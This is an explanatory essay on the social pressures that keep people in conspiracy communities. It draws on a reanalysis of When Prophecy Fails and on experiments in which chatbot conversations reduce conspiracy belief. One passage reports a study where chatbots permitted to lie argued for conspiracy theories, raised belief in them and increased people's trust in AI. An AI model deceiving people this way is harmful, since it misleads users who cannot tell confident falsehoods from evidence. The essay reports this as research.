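Members of a conspiracy community want the respect of people who think that anyone refuting the theory is a fool or a liar, so a member who voices doubt loses standing. In Antarctica, Campanella said he expected people to call him a shill for admitting what he had seen.

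A member usually has friends outside the group, and losing them can make him more likely to stay in it. Suppose a man would lose 20 friends by leaving his group and 30 by staying. If only the number of friends matters, he leaves. But if 15 of the 30 have already stopped speaking to him because his beliefs embarrass them, he has only 15 left to lose by staying, so he stays.

The threat of losing friends can push someone out of a group, but it stops working once those friends have gone, unless they would take him back. If 15 friends have gone and all of them would take him back, he can regain or keep 30 friends by leaving the group, so leaving is again the better choice. Outsiders who want their disapproval to change minds therefore have to make it easy to return, much as a field can get more scientists to admit mistakes by making admission painless.

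### The flood that never came

The best-known study of what believers do when events prove them wrong is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her in messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, pretending to be believers.

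No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away began calling newspapers. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that committed believers who support one another will respond to a refutation by believing more firmly and recruiting harder. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, and *When Prophecy Fails* became standard evidence that facts can't overturn a cherished belief.

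*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses the researchers' recently unsealed notes to dispute almost all of the book's account. The book's theory requires recruitment to increase after the prophecy fails, but Kelly shows that the group had already been recruiting for months. The book says that no publisher took up the announcement that Charles Laughead, a doctor in the group, sent out in August, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

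The book also interprets similar events differently depending on their date. A man who came to sell cemetery plots in early December heard the prophecy explained for over an hour, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. An air force sergeant who called on 18 December got an hour and a half, which the book presents as energetic recruiting.

The observers also influenced the group. Martin took Riecken for a spiritual figure and told him he was "the favorite son of the Most God". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he couldn't afford to doubt, and said, "I've cut every bridge. I've turned my back on the world." Riecken then went back inside and declared that his own doubts had gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about the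 cancelled flood. Laughead's reply and Martin's message are the two most famous signs of persisting belief, and both came after prompting by a psychologist who was looking for such signs.

Laughead's reply is still consistent with the example of the man with two circles of friends, because he had little left to lose by staying. He had just lost his job at a university health centre for promoting the prophecy, and his sister was so worried that she had asked for a social worker to visit his children.

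The belief in the flood did not last, and the group broke up. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later became a spiritual teacher with new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly says none of the volumes defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it. He also points out that Festinger contradicted himself. The 1956 book counts only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in East Lansing, where Laughead lived, but a year later Festinger wrote that 25 to 30 followers had believed completely.

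Researchers who looked for the same effect in other groups mostly didn't find it. Hardyck and Braden found no burst of recruiting in their 1962 study of a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse didn't happen. A Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after a similar prediction failed, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment.

Kelly's evidence is strong on recruitment and on the researchers' interference, but weaker on what each member believed. His main evidence that followers lost their faith is that nobody later wrote about the flood, but people can keep quiet about a belief that has become embarrassing. Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from space. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas argues that their commitment to UFOs deepened, and that Kelly undermines dissonance theory less than he thinks.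 Kelly replies that by Festinger's own standard, Martin's followers needn't have given up aliens, since Festinger didn't expect the Millerites to give up Christianity when their date for Christ's return passed in 1844.

Both men may be right, since people can give up a failed prediction and keep the larger belief. Many QAnon followers expected mass arrests at Joe Biden's inauguration on 20 January 2021. When nothing happened, some wrote that Q had fooled them, while others picked a new date in March. Most conspiracy theories don't predict anything for a specific date, so their believers never have to face a failed prediction like Martin's.

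Kelly also mentions a detail that fits Pinker's argument. Early in 1955, a popular Detroit psychic left one of the undercover observers out of an important séance because she was close to the Laugheads. The failed flood prophecy had made its supporters embarrassing company even among occultists, and everyone there knew that the predicted date had passed. But the psychic was also a friendly rival who had cast doubt on the prophecy beforehand, so she had her own reason to draw attention to its failure.

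### Has social media made more believers?

Without the internet, Martin and the Laugheads found their audience through small magazines, letters and saucer clubs. Some followers had held similar beliefs before they met Martin.

Many people believed in conspiracies before social media too. Sunstein and Vermeule cite a poll from August 2004, when Facebook was a few months old and open only to students at some universities. In that poll, 49% of New York City residents said American officials had known about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance and deliberately failed to act.

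Comparing that figure with a recent one would prove little unless both came from the same question. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand ran two surveys of Americans and found that 72% of people in the first described a conspiracy theory they believed, against 65% in the second. Public opinion hadn't changed between the surveys, but people in the first had been shown a list of 15 conspiracy theories beforehand, which may have suggested answers to them.

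Gallup has polled Americans about President Kennedy's assassination for 60 years. The share who thought more than one person was involved was 52% just after the killing in 1963, 81% in both 1976 and 2001, and 65% in 2023. The belief spread before social media existed and declined as social media grew. One conspiracy theory can't represent all of them, though, and an old one may lose followers to newer ones.

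The internet may have done more to connect conspiracy believers than to increase their number. If one person in 5,000 is willing to believe that the Earth is flat, a town of 20,000 contains four of them, who will probably never find out about one another. A country of 300 million contains 60,000, enough to support channels, conferences and friendships. Someone who would once have kept an odd opinion private now has a group in which to gain standing, and could lose that standing by expressing doubt.

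### Arguing with a chatbot

If believers protect their theories because they need them, evidence should hardly change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this prediction with the language model GPT-4 Turbo in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They suspected that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because the evidence was too general. Believers often know a great deal about their subject, and two people can hold the same theory for different reasons.

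Each participant described a conspiracy theory in their own words, gave their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot received these answers and instructions to persuade the participant out of the belief. The two then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A randomly chosen comparison group talked to the chatbot about firefighters, American health care, or cats and dogs.

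Belief fell by 21% in the first experiment, against 1% in the comparison group, and by 19% against 3% in the second. Someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 63, still thinking the theory more likely true than false. But 27% of the people in the first experiment dropped below the midpoint. Belief had not risen again when the researchers asked ten days and two months later.

The effect was smaller for the people one would expect to be hardest to reach, but it didn't vanish.

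| Group | Fall in belief compared with the comparison group, in points |
|---|---|
| Everyone, first experiment | 16.8 |
| Everyone, second experiment | 12.3 |
| Theories about Covid-19 | 11.8 |
| Theories about fraud in the 2020 election | 10.6 |
| People who called the theory as important as possible to their beliefs | 5.8 |

The true value of the last figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points. People who trusted institutions and AI less also moved less, as Nguyen's account of echo chambers would predict, but those with minimal trust in AI still typically moved by about 10 points.

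A professional fact-checker rated a sample of 128 of the chatbot's claims and found 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, and the chatbot didn't reduce their belief in it. They were too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the quality of the evidence mattered, not just the chatbot's fluency.

These numbers come from the original paper, to which *Science* attached an expression of concern in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their participant-screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data that September, with 2,094 participants instead of 2,190, and still found a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan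 Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* that fact-checks and alternative explanations reduce conspiracy beliefs only modestly.

### Why it worked

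Later experiments by the same group and others suggest that the chatbot persuades people with facts. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation, and the effect survived most of the changes. A study of antisemitic conspiracy theories by the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, attributes the effect mainly to the factual content of the chatbot's replies. Most participants who felt persuaded also mentioned the chatbot's reliance on evidence, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, though people's accounts of what persuaded them may be unreliable.

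Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied a belief that divides the parties by recruiting 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 election. One chatbot answered each person's claims with facts, and another also fitted its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than a flat statement that the claim was wrong, and the appeal to values had no detectable additional effect. Belief fell most among the firmest believers, perhaps partly because they started with the highest levels of belief.

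The conversations also work on theories that are only days old. After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, some Democrats thought the attack was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 789 Americans talked to a chatbot about the theories, talked to it about something irrelevant, or read a fact sheet. Talking about the theories lowered belief in them by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other two conditions, so facts weren't enough unless they answered what the person had said.

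*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) makes it less clear that truth explains these results. In this newer study, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. Some chatbots argued against the theory, and others, which were allowed to lie, argued for it. Both kinds substantially changed people's beliefs. People found the chatbots that promoted conspiracies more informative, and trusted AI more after talking to them.

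Truth did have some advantages. The chatbots that argued against the conspiracy theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of those that argued for it. Telling a model to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. Evidence can change people's minds about conspiracy theories, but people can't always tell good evidence from false claims made confidently. People in conspiracy communities are in roughly this position, except that they hear only the false claims.

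### Backing down with nobody watching

Unlike an argument on a forum, a conversation with a chatbot is also private, so participants can change their minds without their friends finding out. That should remove much of the fear of losing face. If this fear keeps people loyal to their theories, privacy might explain why the chatbot did so well.

The closest test is *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people. An AI wrote every message, but some participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Their belief in conspiracy theories fell too, which suggests that people didn't change their minds only because a machine can't look down on them.

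But the experiment changed the speaker and kept the audience the same. A believer may not care what an unknown expert thinks of him but still care very much what 40 people in his chat group think. None of these experiments had people change their minds in front of fellow believers.

It would be easy to run an experiment on whether an audience makes people less likely to give up a conspiracy theory. Before the conversation, half the participants would be told that a few people who share their theory will see how they rate it afterwards, and the other half that nobody will. If belief normally falls by 12 points, and an audience cuts this to 9, the researchers would need about 420 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also ask for a second, secret rating, because an audience might stop people from changing their minds or only from saying so.

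What people say in public may not match what they believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories greatly improved the posts, while those that argued for them hardly affected the posts even though they had raised belief, perhaps because people hesitate to promote a conspiracy theory under their own name even when they half believe it. That would be the sort of embarrassment Pinker hopes for, although it restrained what people wrote without lowering their belief. The posts were never published, so the experiment may not show how people behave among friends who would approve.

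The participants also differed from the members of a conspiracy community, as they were Americans who take surveys for money. Costello, Pennycook and Rand say they don't know whether the conversations would work on people who are active in such groups, and they doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to the chatbot. The two-month follow-up is encouraging because the participants had presumably gone back to their usual friends and websites in the meantime, but they gave their later ratings in private too.

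Suppose all 100 members of a forum tried it and 27 stopped believing, the same share as in the first experiment. None of the 27 would know about the others, so each would still think that leaving meant losing 99 friends. Some would go on posting as before, and a newcomer reading the forum that week might see no sign that anyone had changed their mind.
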